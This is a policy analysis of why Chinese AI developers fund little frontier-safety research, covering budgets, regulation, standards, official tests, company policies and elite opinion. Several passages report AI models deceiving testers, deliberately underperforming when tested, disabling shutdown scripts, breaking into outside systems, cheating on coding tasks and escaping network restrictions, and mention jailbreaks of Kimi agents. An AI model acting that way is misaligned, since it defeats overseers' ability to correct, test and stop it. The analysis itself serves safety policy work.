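Funders also face limits at home. American law does not generally ban grants to Chinese researchers, but a private foundation must either establish that a foreign recipient is equivalent to an American charity or take formal responsibility for monitoring how the recipient spends the money. It must also check recipients against sanctions lists. In March 2025, the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the academy. The listing does not itself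 forbid a gift of money, but a foundation might not want to defend such a gift in Washington. European funders must also follow sanctions and export controls, as well as charity rules that vary by country.

Foreign foundations can pay for work outside China more easily than for work inside it. They can fund scholarships for Chinese students abroad, free software that Chinese groups can use, and tests of Chinese open-weight models. None of these creates a job in China, although a student may take the skills home.

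### What a team of 30 would cost

The following budget is for a team of 30 in Beijing or Shanghai that studies large models and agents. The team has four senior researchers, ten experienced ones, twelve juniors and four support staff. All the inputs are assumptions, not published rates.

In the middle case, a senior researcher earns 3 million yuan a year, an experienced one 1.5 million, a junior one 800,000 and a support staff member 500,000. Overheads, such as social insurance, offices and travel, add 30 per cent to the wage bill. The team rents 256 high-end chips all year at 15 yuan an hour each. It also spends 5 million yuan on outside experts, such as biologists, and on access to other companies' models.

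The lean case, which might suit an institute or university, assumes half the pay and 64 chips rented at 10 yuan an hour. The expensive case assumes double the pay and 1,024 chips rented at 20 yuan an hour.

| Annual cost, million yuan | Lean | Middle | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 19.3 | 38.6 | 77.2 |
| Overheads | 5.8 | 11.6 | 23.2 |
| Compute | 5.6 | 33.6 | 179.4 |
| Outside experts and model access | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
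| Total | 32.7 | 88.8 | 289.8 |
| Total in dollars | $4.7 million | $12.7 million | $41.4 million |

Compute accounts for most of the difference between the lean and expensive budgets. Pay is four times as high in the expensive budget, while compute costs 32 times as much. A team that mainly tests finished models could manage with the lean budget, but one that retrains large models to see how misbehaviour develops would need something closer to the expensive one. A developer that owns its chips would not have to rent them, but safety research would take up training time on hardware that is scarce in China.

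DeepSeek could pay for the middle team for five years with 444 million yuan, which is less than 1 per cent of its funding round. Five years of the expensive team would take about 3 per cent. DeepSeek also has to buy chips and pay all its other staff from that money, so the cost would feel larger to a manager than these percentages suggest. A team of 30 would be about a tenth of DeepSeek's staff of just over 300, a far larger share than it would take of the company's money.

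METR, in California, and Apollo Research, in London, are useful comparisons because both are independent organisations that test advanced models. If each has 30 staff, at a full annual cost of $350,000 a head for METR and $250,000 for Apollo, their annual budgets are about $10.5 million and $7.5 million. These estimates do not come from the organisations' accounts, and they exclude any free compute or model access. Excluding compute, the middle Chinese team would cost $7.9 million, which is between the two. Such an organisation in China would probably cost about as much as its Western equivalents, because its budget is based on good AI researchers there being well paid too.

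The middle budget also equals 0.6 per cent of what Chinese donors gave to scientific research in 2023. The ETO digest includes a report that the government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in national AI computing infrastructure. Reserving 0.1 per cent of that for safety research would provide 2 billion yuan, enough to cover a year of compute for about 60 middle-sized teams.

### Whether money is the real shortage

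Independent groups mainly lack money, so ChinaTalk's explanation fits them well. They cannot easily accept foreign grants, they have few Chinese donors, and most of their potential customers want help with the regulator's list. They would struggle to raise even the lean team's 33 million yuan a year.

Money is less of an obstacle for developers and large state-backed institutes. DeepSeek and ByteDance could each pay for a safety team of 30 without raising more money, and a city government could probably do so from an existing institute's budget. These organisations need someone with authority who will set aside posts and chips for safety, and keep them there when another project falls behind. Because they also have most of the people and models that frontier safety research needs, money overall seems less scarce than people willing to direct it to safety.

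A donor could test whether lack of money is the main obstacle by offering to fund ten frontier-safety posts, and the compute they need, at each of several developers, on the condition that the researchers publish their results. If several developers accepted and filled the posts, lack of money would be a bigger obstacle than it appears. If they declined, or gave the posts to people who write content-safety questions, more funding would not solve the problem.

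## What would make a company assign people to safety

A manager at an AI developer could reasonably turn down ten funded safety posts. The new researchers would need access to the unreleased model and time from people who are busy with the next launch. Managers get into trouble when officials reject a model or a competitor launches first, but nobody would be in trouble if the safety research never happened. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and already consider the existing rules burdensome. New rules or incentives may therefore produce no research if paperwork is an easier way to satisfy them.

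### What the law requires

The rules that developers can least easily ignore are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which date from August 2023. They apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists what a provider has to show in the security assessment before launch: that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects people's rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

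A national standard turns these aims into tests for the 31 listed risks. Under the standard, a company chooses and filters its training data, puts its question bank to the model, marks the answers, fixes the failures and tests again. After launch, it has to keep monitoring the service and respond quickly to problems. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company that wants approval has little reason to risk using another method.

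Marking the answers would take about 60 per cent of one person's working time at a company that tests eight models a year. This assumes that two people each read the answers to the minimum 2,000 questions at two minutes an answer, which takes them about 133 hours per model between them. The rest of the job is harder to plan. Retraining a model to fix its answer about Taiwan may spoil an answer about something else, so the testing starts again. A political event can add new questions within days, and somebody has to be on call when a user posts a forbidden answer online. A content-safety team therefore can't easily lend ten people to a six-month study of deception if a launch is due in the fourth month.

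Because of these rules, companies spend money on compliance but almost none on frontier-safety research. Companies have still learned to hold a launch until a model passes a test, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard's numerical thresholds show regulators are willing to set measurable requirements. A new section on weapons or resistance to shutdown would apply to every large developer at once, but its effect would depend on the test. If the regulator published 500 shutdown scenarios, developers could train their models to pass them. Keeping the scenarios secret until the test would give developers more reason to find out why their models resist shutdown.

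China's rules do not require regular red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, according to Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In remarks quoted in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she says that frontier regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI, but the revision created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

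The rules on agents are closer to frontier safety. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, believes would be the first in the world.

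That standard could become the strongest legal incentive for frontier-safety work in China, depending on what it requires. Product engineers can meet a requirement that agents keep a log and ask before spending money. But if a developer had to prove that its agent obeys a stop command even when stopping means failing the task, the developer would need experiments like Fangcun's shutdown tests and people who can interpret the results.

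### Guidance that may become rules

Chinese officials often describe a risk in guidance before they regulate it. The main guidance on AI comes from the standards committee TC260, which released its latest framework on 14 September 2026 (TMTPost, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is quite specific about loss of control. It warns that a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task, deceive its testers or hide its real abilities. One passage describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. The preface also says AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control. A safety researcher could use these passages to propose projects to a manager.

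The same framework covers biased training data, companion robots that encourage emotional dependence, and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. A company could work on the framework's recommendations for a year without studying deception.

It could also ignore them without breaking a law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the version before Framework 3.0 as non-binding, but said it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Framework 3.0 continues that series. It grades risk by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that there are five grades. Because the framework is guidance, a developer takes on no legal duty when its model reaches a higher grade.

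OhmyNews also describes regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that exempt companies from liability under certain conditions. Liability could discourage testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability then has a record showing that it knew. If the exemption protects companies that report such findings, managers have less reason to avoid looking for them. An exemption that protects only new products on trial would mainly encourage companies to launch more of them.

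Managers probably expect the guidance to stay non-binding for some time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which discusses the 2025 version, says that the internet regulator has not hurried to issue new binding laws and instead maintains its influence through TC260's annual updates. The content-safety standard took effect 27 months after the Interim Measures. At that pace, a standard based on the new framework's passages about loss of control would take effect in December 2028, although the agent standard may come sooner because drafting has begun.

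In March 2026 TC260 set up the AI safety working group that Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs. Its vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a police research institute, a state centre for evaluating IT security and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China*. TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate people, but none of them covers weapons or deception. China's first national AI security standards, completed in 2025, also concentrated on current harms.

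Developers have a reason to help write standards, because a company that knows how a test works is more likely to pass it. Several helped write the content standards. To have the same influence over agent standards, a developer needs at least a few employees who understand the subject. These employees may spend more time in meetings than on experiments, but they could become the first members of a research team.

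A national leader's words can make a safety team easier to defend. In July 2026, Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in his speech at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, but doubts that he meant what safety researchers mean by it. A manager could quote the speech to defend a team's budget, but it doesn't indicate how many people to hire.

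### Official tests

CAICT has tested Chinese models on questions close to frontier safety. In July 2025 it released results for 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. One concern was how often someone without expertise could get complete attack code from a model.

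Most of the published results were anonymous, which limited their effect on the companies. Only four of the 15 models were rated better than medium risk, so a customer could work out that at least five of Alibaba's nine were medium or high risk, but not which ones. A manager whose model did badly was therefore unlikely to lose sales over it.

In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to include model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the frontier risks systematically. Systematic tests may not come soon, since a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT itself, has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

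Companies can show customers their certificates from CAICT's tests, but they choose which models to register and can register only those they expect to pass. A company may hire someone to prepare for the test, but it has little reason to study problems that the test does not cover.

Publishing every flagship model's results by name would probably do more. A table showing whose agents most often disable their monitors would give engineers who care about leaderboards another ranking to improve. They might train on the test, as companies do with programming benchmarks, so CAICT would have to change the scenarios often and keep some secret.

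### Promises and frontier safety policies

A state-backed industry alliance organised the December 2024 pledge, whose signatories promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red-teaming and alignment checks. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) hoped that American and Chinese companies could build on such promises to agree on common measures. A July 2025 update to the pledge added the risk that people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on agent safety through the same alliance.

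There is little public evidence that the signatories have kept these promises. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek's reported but unpublished tests covered self-replication and cyberattacks. Few Chinese releases come with any published safety results. The promises are also easy to keep, because the passages that Zhang and colleagues quote name no particular tests, thresholds or deadlines. A company could fulfil the promise to assess a model before release with the content test that the law already requires. A pledge may still help employees raise concerns, because they can point to something their company signed.

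A frontier safety policy is more demanding, since the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. IT Home's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported on 3 December that DeepSeek had published a summary of such a policy. The policy has three levels.

| Level | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Nothing further: it may offer the model and publish the weights |
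| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the model against its red lines, apply strict safeguards and obtain explicit approval. To publish the weights, it must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analyse the model against its red lines. It may publish the weights only if it can show, and has recorded internally, that the remaining risk is well short of those lines |

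The test without guardrails is especially useful for an open-weight model, since users can remove those guardrails. Someone has to run that test and the red-line analysis for each model at L2, so the policy should create regular work for people who understand severe risks.

Its weakness is that the levels depend on what competitors have released. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model in March that can carry out a serious cyberattack and is stronger than any open-weight model, which puts it at L2. If Moonshot publishes the weights of a stronger model in April, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and the extra requirements no longer apply. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that its release would then add little danger, since attackers would already have something better. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would relax the conditions for the next, and the safeguards would depend on the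 least careful company. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to complete an attack from start to finish, would avoid this problem.

Zhang and colleagues want the government to make frontier safety policies compulsory as part of China's emergency-response system. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under the proposal, a developer would prepare by announcing its tests, the results that would count as dangerous, and the measures that would follow. It would then repeat the tests at set intervals to provide early warning.

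This approach has a political advantage because it uses a system that officials already run. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 issued an emergency guide for generative AI, with ten types of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues point to similar requirements elsewhere, such as California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

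Compulsory tests at set intervals would give somebody a permanent job with regular deadlines in frontier safety, as the monthly question update does in content safety. Companies would pay for testing first, and for research when a result needed explaining. But officials would need their own experts to judge developers' policies, since a developer could otherwise set its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them. The government has not adopted the proposal. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have also included a duty to monitor for catastrophic failures in their plans for a model law on AI, but it is unclear whether China will pass a general AI law.

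### What three companies did in 2026

ByteDance made its data and safety department, formed in August, a top-level part of the company, alongside Seed and the Chinese video app Douyin. TechNode reports that the department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Someone in that position can presumably get a meeting with anyone in the company. But nearly all of the department's reported duties concern training data, so its high rank does not mean that ByteDance ranks frontier safety as highly. The Alignment and Preparedness department, whose work is much closer to frontier safety, is lower down, inside Seed.

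Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows that a company can have mixed motives. It promoted the model's skill at finding security flaws and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. Z.ai also delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

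Such a delay gives software companies time to fix flaws before attackers can run the model privately. It is also one of the cheaper precautions for the developer, which can sell access through its own service in the meantime. It could even bring in money, since customers who would have downloaded the model have to pay or wait. Other open-weight developers could copy the delay without losing much, but because it requires so little sacrifice, it does not show that Z.ai would make a large one for safety. It also requires few researchers, who only have to measure the cyber risk and decide when it has become acceptable.

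Moonshot probably gave up more by limiting cyber misuse, since a model that is worse at attacking systems may also be worse at some legitimate security work. Ding and Anderson connect the cuts at Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent with a proposed export ban, so the prospect of losing foreign sales may have mattered as much as the danger of misuse. Mint reported that Moonshot also began a review after outside researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The review could improve the agents' refusals within weeks, but it would count as moving researchers into safety only if some of the people involved kept working on the problem after the publicity faded.

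### The cost of delay and the customers who might pay for it

Chinese models do not stay near the top for long. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on one index in about two months, so a two-week delay for safety tests would have used up roughly a quarter of that time. The manager responsible for the launch would notice the lost time immediately, but would not see an accident that the tests prevented, and that accident might have harmed another company's customers.

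Delays by American developers could either reduce or increase the competitive pressure on Chinese ones. Axios describes Chinese laboratories pressing ahead with cyber skills while some American ones slow their releases over security risks. A Chinese manager may see those delays as a chance to catch up. But the nearest competitors of Z.ai or MiniMax are other Chinese developers, who have not slowed down. If the regulator required the same testing period of every company, that would help reduce the pressure, since they would all lose the same two weeks.

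A shortage of chips makes managers less willing to wait. Lawfare reports that practically every AI researcher its contributors spoke to in China complained about too little compute. Several people told Graylin that laboratories short of compute are more likely to cut corners on safety, though they also wanted the United States to relax its export controls and so had a reason to say this. Their argument is less convincing for testing before release, since a company with enough compute to train a flagship model has enough to test it. It is more convincing for research that requires training a second version to find out where a behaviour came from, because that takes chips that could have gone into the next model.

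Open-weight release also weakens a developer's incentive to fix faults that harm customers. A developer that runs its model as a service sees customers' complaints and may lose their business if an agent deletes their files. A company that downloads the weights may never contact the developer, pays it nothing, and can change the model so much that nobody knows who caused a problem. Open release does help outside researchers find faults, which can embarrass the developer into fixing them. Graylin's contacts described openness as mainly a commercial choice, so a developer might reconsider it for a particular model if customers or regulators made careless release more expensive.

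Foreign customers may be the best commercial reason for Chinese laboratories to do frontier-safety work. Graylin found that text models and general assistants earn little in China, and that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. A foreign airline that wants an agent to rebook passengers could ask for evidence that the agent stays within its permissions. But many customers will probably ask about data protection first, which would lead laboratories to hire more security engineers without starting new research.

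Foreign regulators can ask for more. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes setting risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. A Chinese developer that sells a model with systemic risk in Europe has a reason to employ people who can define and test for those tiers. DeepSeek also uses the term "systemic risk" in its new policy, which may mean it wrote the policy partly for European readers.

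DeepSeek may be able to delay a launch longer than its competitors. According to Graylin, it has no conventional business model, and its valuation rests partly on expected state support. A listed company like MiniMax has to explain a late launch to shareholders. However, state support could come with pressure on DeepSeek to keep China competitive.

### How companies respond to incidents

Incidents have led American developers to accept restrictions and delays that they might otherwise have resisted. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models in training have no live internet access. In September a model in training got round the network restrictions through a configuration flaw, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company can now halt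 research models' output within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI also requires more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, also after incidents. If it had around 2,500 staff, that was 6 per cent of them. The same share of DeepSeek's staff would be 18 people. A company can make such a move quickly because product engineers already know the systems that need repair. But engineers who strengthen access controls and reduce outages do not find out why a model deceives its users. Anthropic already had researchers working on that question, so it could use the engineers to strengthen other defences. A Chinese developer without such researchers that made the same move would become more secure but would still have nobody studying deception.

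Chinese developers have described their agents' misbehaviour mostly in technical papers that few customers read. Moonshot's review followed outsiders' findings. Public tests of Chinese models may therefore be a practical way to create some of the pressure that an incident would, without anyone getting hurt. Companies under this pressure tend to favour quick repairs, so a safety advocate inside the company would do well to have a proposal for a permanent team ready before the next bad result.

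### Terms a lasting team would need

A permanent safety team needs compute that other teams cannot simply take. A developer might reserve 5 per cent of its chips for safety and let the training team borrow them only if it returned the same number of chip-hours within three months. Without such a rule, the training team would be most likely to borrow chips just before a launch, when the safety team needs them to test the unreleased model. The safety team also needs access to that model early enough to repeat an experiment that gives a surprising result.

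Researchers should know before they start which results they can publish. A paper about a model's bad behaviour may embarrass the company, so a product manager who is asked for permission only at the end has good reason to refuse. The company could agree to withhold working exploits and customer data, decide on everything else within 30 days, and let the researchers describe their methods even when they cannot name the model. Alibaba has published unflattering results about Qwen, which suggests that a Chinese developer can tolerate such papers. Safety researchers should also be listed as authors on the model's technical report, which future employers are more likely to read than an internal memo.

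Promotion is harder to arrange because good safety work can make a colleague's project look worse. A researcher might find, for example, that a coding agent has been cheating, and its score might drop by eight points once the problem is fixed. If the head of the coding team decides her promotion, she has a strong reason to study something else. Someone outside the product teams should judge her work and give credit for careful tests that find no problem as well as for alarming discoveries. The senior safety post also needs the same pay grade as the head of pre-training, or ambitious people will spend a year in safety and then move on.

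A safety team's say over releases can range from writing a memo to stopping a launch. A veto may be more than any founder would accept. A more realistic rule would let the head of safety delay a release for two weeks and allow only the chief executive to overrule the delay, in writing and with reasons. DeepSeek's requirement of "explicit approval" at L2 could work this way if whoever approves the release is not also responsible for launching on time. At ByteDance, Wu Yonghui oversees both Seed's models and its safety department, so he can settle a dispute quickly but has to choose between his own two goals.

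A founder who grants these terms can withdraw them just as easily. A developer that wants researchers to rely on them could publish them with its frontier safety policy, so that staff and customers would notice any change.

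## Whether beliefs and culture stand in the way

A safety team's compute and its power over releases depend on a founder or research head who thinks the work is worthwhile. China may have few such teams because researchers and their managers find the severe risks unconvincing or regard them as somebody else's concern. Alternatively, many people may be willing to do the work if it offers a good salary and a career. If disbelief is the obstacle, new safety posts will go to people who treat them like any other job. But persuading more researchers will not give them anywhere to do the work if good jobs are lacking.

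### An insider's view from 2023

In 2023 a Chinese writer using the name Lao Mein posted *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Lao Mein argued that advocates had spent more than five years trying to build a safety field in China and had achieved nothing, and that the Chinese forums on the subject were full of expatriates who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas.

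Lao Mein partly blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has supported much Western safety work. In Lao Mein's account, many Chinese people find it childish to want to change the world and assume that anyone who volunteers has nothing better to do. Coworkers who heard about AI risk did not dispute it. They found it interesting, said they might change jobs for high pay, and went back to work.

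Lao Mein proposed overpaying safety researchers and letting them tell their friends, an idea developed further in *AI Safety in China: Part 2*. Lao Mein argued that ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would do more to build a field than ten expatriates promoting the subject in Beijing. A competent graduate might cost about $30,000 a year, so ten would cost $300,000 a year, excluding chips. In the second essay, Lao Mein also criticised safety employers who hire only people certain never to work on capabilities, a condition Lao Mein said Chinese researchers find repugnant.

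This is the view of one person, Lao Mein, who wanted a job in the field and was thinking of asking for funding. A coworker can also say that a well-paid job sounds tempting without committing to anything. One reader with Chinese friends replied that many young people in China want to do good, and that an interview on AI safety in a Chinese magazine had drawn more than 100,000 views. Lao Mein's own essays partly support the other explanation, since Lao Mein writes of the Chinese in the second essay that "we don't think it's a real issue yet".

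The field has since grown in a way that Lao Mein did not expect. The second essay gave a guess of 10 to 20 people with safety jobs in China, fewer than ten of them in technical alignment. Concordia AI listed 13 research groups that October, so the guess probably missed academics who did safety research under another name. By April 2026 it listed 28 groups, most of them at universities, which presumably paid the researchers their usual salaries.

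Lao Mein's argument has held up better for companies. When a reader suggested setting up "alignment departments" inside technology firms, Lao Mein liked the idea but thought people would forget about alignment until they could make a career of it. ByteDance created such a department only in October 2026. ChinaTalk's account of the pressure in Beijing to find a "real" job also fits the argument. The Moonshot technicians who called safety research "overrated" are evidence against it, because they already had good jobs and were judging the research itself.

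### What senior scientists believe

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have worried about advanced AI for years. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. He was hopeful but admitted that nobody knew whether such machines would be angels or devils. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on countermeasures against the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

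*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Logogram, finds the 2021 paper confused in places but close to Western work in the problems it lists. It also notes that Huang's academy has not become a major producer of safety research. By mid-2025 Huang preferred building better defences to slowing development, which he compared to making a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. His forecasts may explain why the academy does so little, since he has consistently expected human-level AI in about 2045. Someone who thinks the danger is 20 years away can sincerely call for more safety research and still use this year's chips for other work.

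Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would then rise at 45 degrees. Unlike Huang's academy, his laboratory does a lot of safety research, though some of this work is less about safety than its label suggests. Zhou has described the laboratory's SafeWork projects as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but the Logogram essay finds that the main one, SafeWork-R1, uses much the same training steps as any leading model.

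Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped found the university's AI research group in 1978, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He was referring to the unpredictability of neural networks, and he gave bias and deepfake fraud as examples of present harm. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such risks.

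Most of these remarks were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so the speakers were probably not trying to reassure foreigners. The older remarks are better evidence of sincere belief, because a Chinese scientist had little to gain by writing about superintelligence in 2015, while one who warns about it now may be repeating Party publications. Huang, Zhou and Zhang are also unusually vocal, so their views are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks. But the contrast between Huang and Zhou shows that concern at the top of an institute is not enough to produce safety research.

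### Developers who want superintelligence

According to Colville, Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the company's goals are superintelligence (AI more intelligent than people) and recursive self-improvement (an AI system repeatedly making itself more capable). The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

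Pursuing superintelligence does not show that Tang thinks it is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about the dangers for years while building ever stronger models. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. If that is right, they would worry about agents that cheat or help hackers, and much less about a system nobody could stop. This matches the safety research Chinese developers have published so far, although commercial motives would produce the same pattern.

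Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that worry American developers, and suggested that Chinese companies might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). This is a poor reason to wait, because the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind and a new safety researcher needs about that long to learn the basics. Some Chinese developers have already met these problems. According to Colville, DeepSeek has described a model that reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had closed other routes, and that tried to forge official system instructions.

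Xu's doubt is about timing, so it should be easier to change than a belief that AI could never escape control. His engineers would need to see such behaviour in their own models.

### Whether official views moved in 2026

According to *AI Safety in China*, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025. It rated each risk on severity, likelihood and how mature the technology was. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, as a medium priority, because they are likely, though less harmful.

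CAICT therefore accepted that loss of control would be extremely serious, and it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But a method that gives so much weight to near-term likelihood can rank a rare catastrophe too low. In an invented example, 50 data leaks a year at 10 million yuan each would cost 500 million yuan a year. A disaster that would cost 100 trillion yuan and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected annual cost of 10 billion yuan, 20 times as much.

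In 2026, warnings about loss of control appeared in more authoritative publications. Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, that it would be better to slow down slightly than to rush into danger. He also doubted that training on human feedback, the usual way to give models human values, would work on a superintelligence. China Daily ran an English version of the interview in February under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*.

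On 30 September Zeng made the argument to Party officials in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains them. Colville reports that Zeng wanted no one to deploy superintelligence until scientists had confirmed that people could control it, and wanted humans involved in any recursive self-improvement. If countries kept putting competition before governance, he wrote, an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be only a matter of time. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the school, had already based a proposal for AI safety limits on the same comparison in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025).

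The strongest statement appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. The article warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slower development. Some readers may also take the article as the journal's own view.

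Not all government advisers have become more worried. Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters most and that fears should not hold it back, according to a South China Morning Post report carried by TASS. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper with Huang, so he knows the arguments. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or go beyond their design limits. Frontier-safety researchers worry about these same systems, and regulators could not enforce such a rule without good tests for these behaviours. Gao's position could therefore justify a sizeable research programme.

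Another adviser, Gong Ke, objected partly to the people giving the warnings. He recommended ignoring influential figures with interests of their own and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, similarly argued in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit them. A manager in Hangzhou who takes this view might dismiss a warning from a Californian company as an attempt to hold China back, but a test conducted in Shanghai could still persuade them.

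Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend work on specific high-risk AI technologies. He acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law.

Official publications treated loss of control more seriously in 2026, but it is much less clear that officials gave it a higher priority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found in September that policymakers still largely saw AI as "a powerful but governable technology". If CAICT ranked the risks again by the same method and moved loss of control up, that would be better evidence of a change in priority than another article expressing concern.

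### What surveys can and cannot show

The most useful survey is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). Researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University on 18–20 April 2024. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each person between 3 and 20 yuan. Several questions closely followed ones from polls of American adults.

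| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Should the world pause large-scale AI development for at least six months? | 35% agreed, 43% disagreed | 51–61% in favour, 19–25% against |
| Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought it very or somewhat likely |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |

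The students seem less worried about extreme risks than Americans, but the comparison is rough. The Americans answered about a year earlier, when the pause letter was in the news, and often chose from a scale of likelihood instead of agreeing or disagreeing. On some questions the two groups were similar. Both ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction. Thirty-one per cent of the students worried about AI's effects on their daily lives, while at most 28 per cent of Americans worried more than a little, since 72 per cent worried little or not at all.

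Chinese optimism about AI coexists with support for regulation. Eighty per cent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate it. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, Zeng Yi's research organisation, found a similar pattern in a separate Chinese sample. Only 27 per cent supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but 91 per cent supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for large models used in social services.

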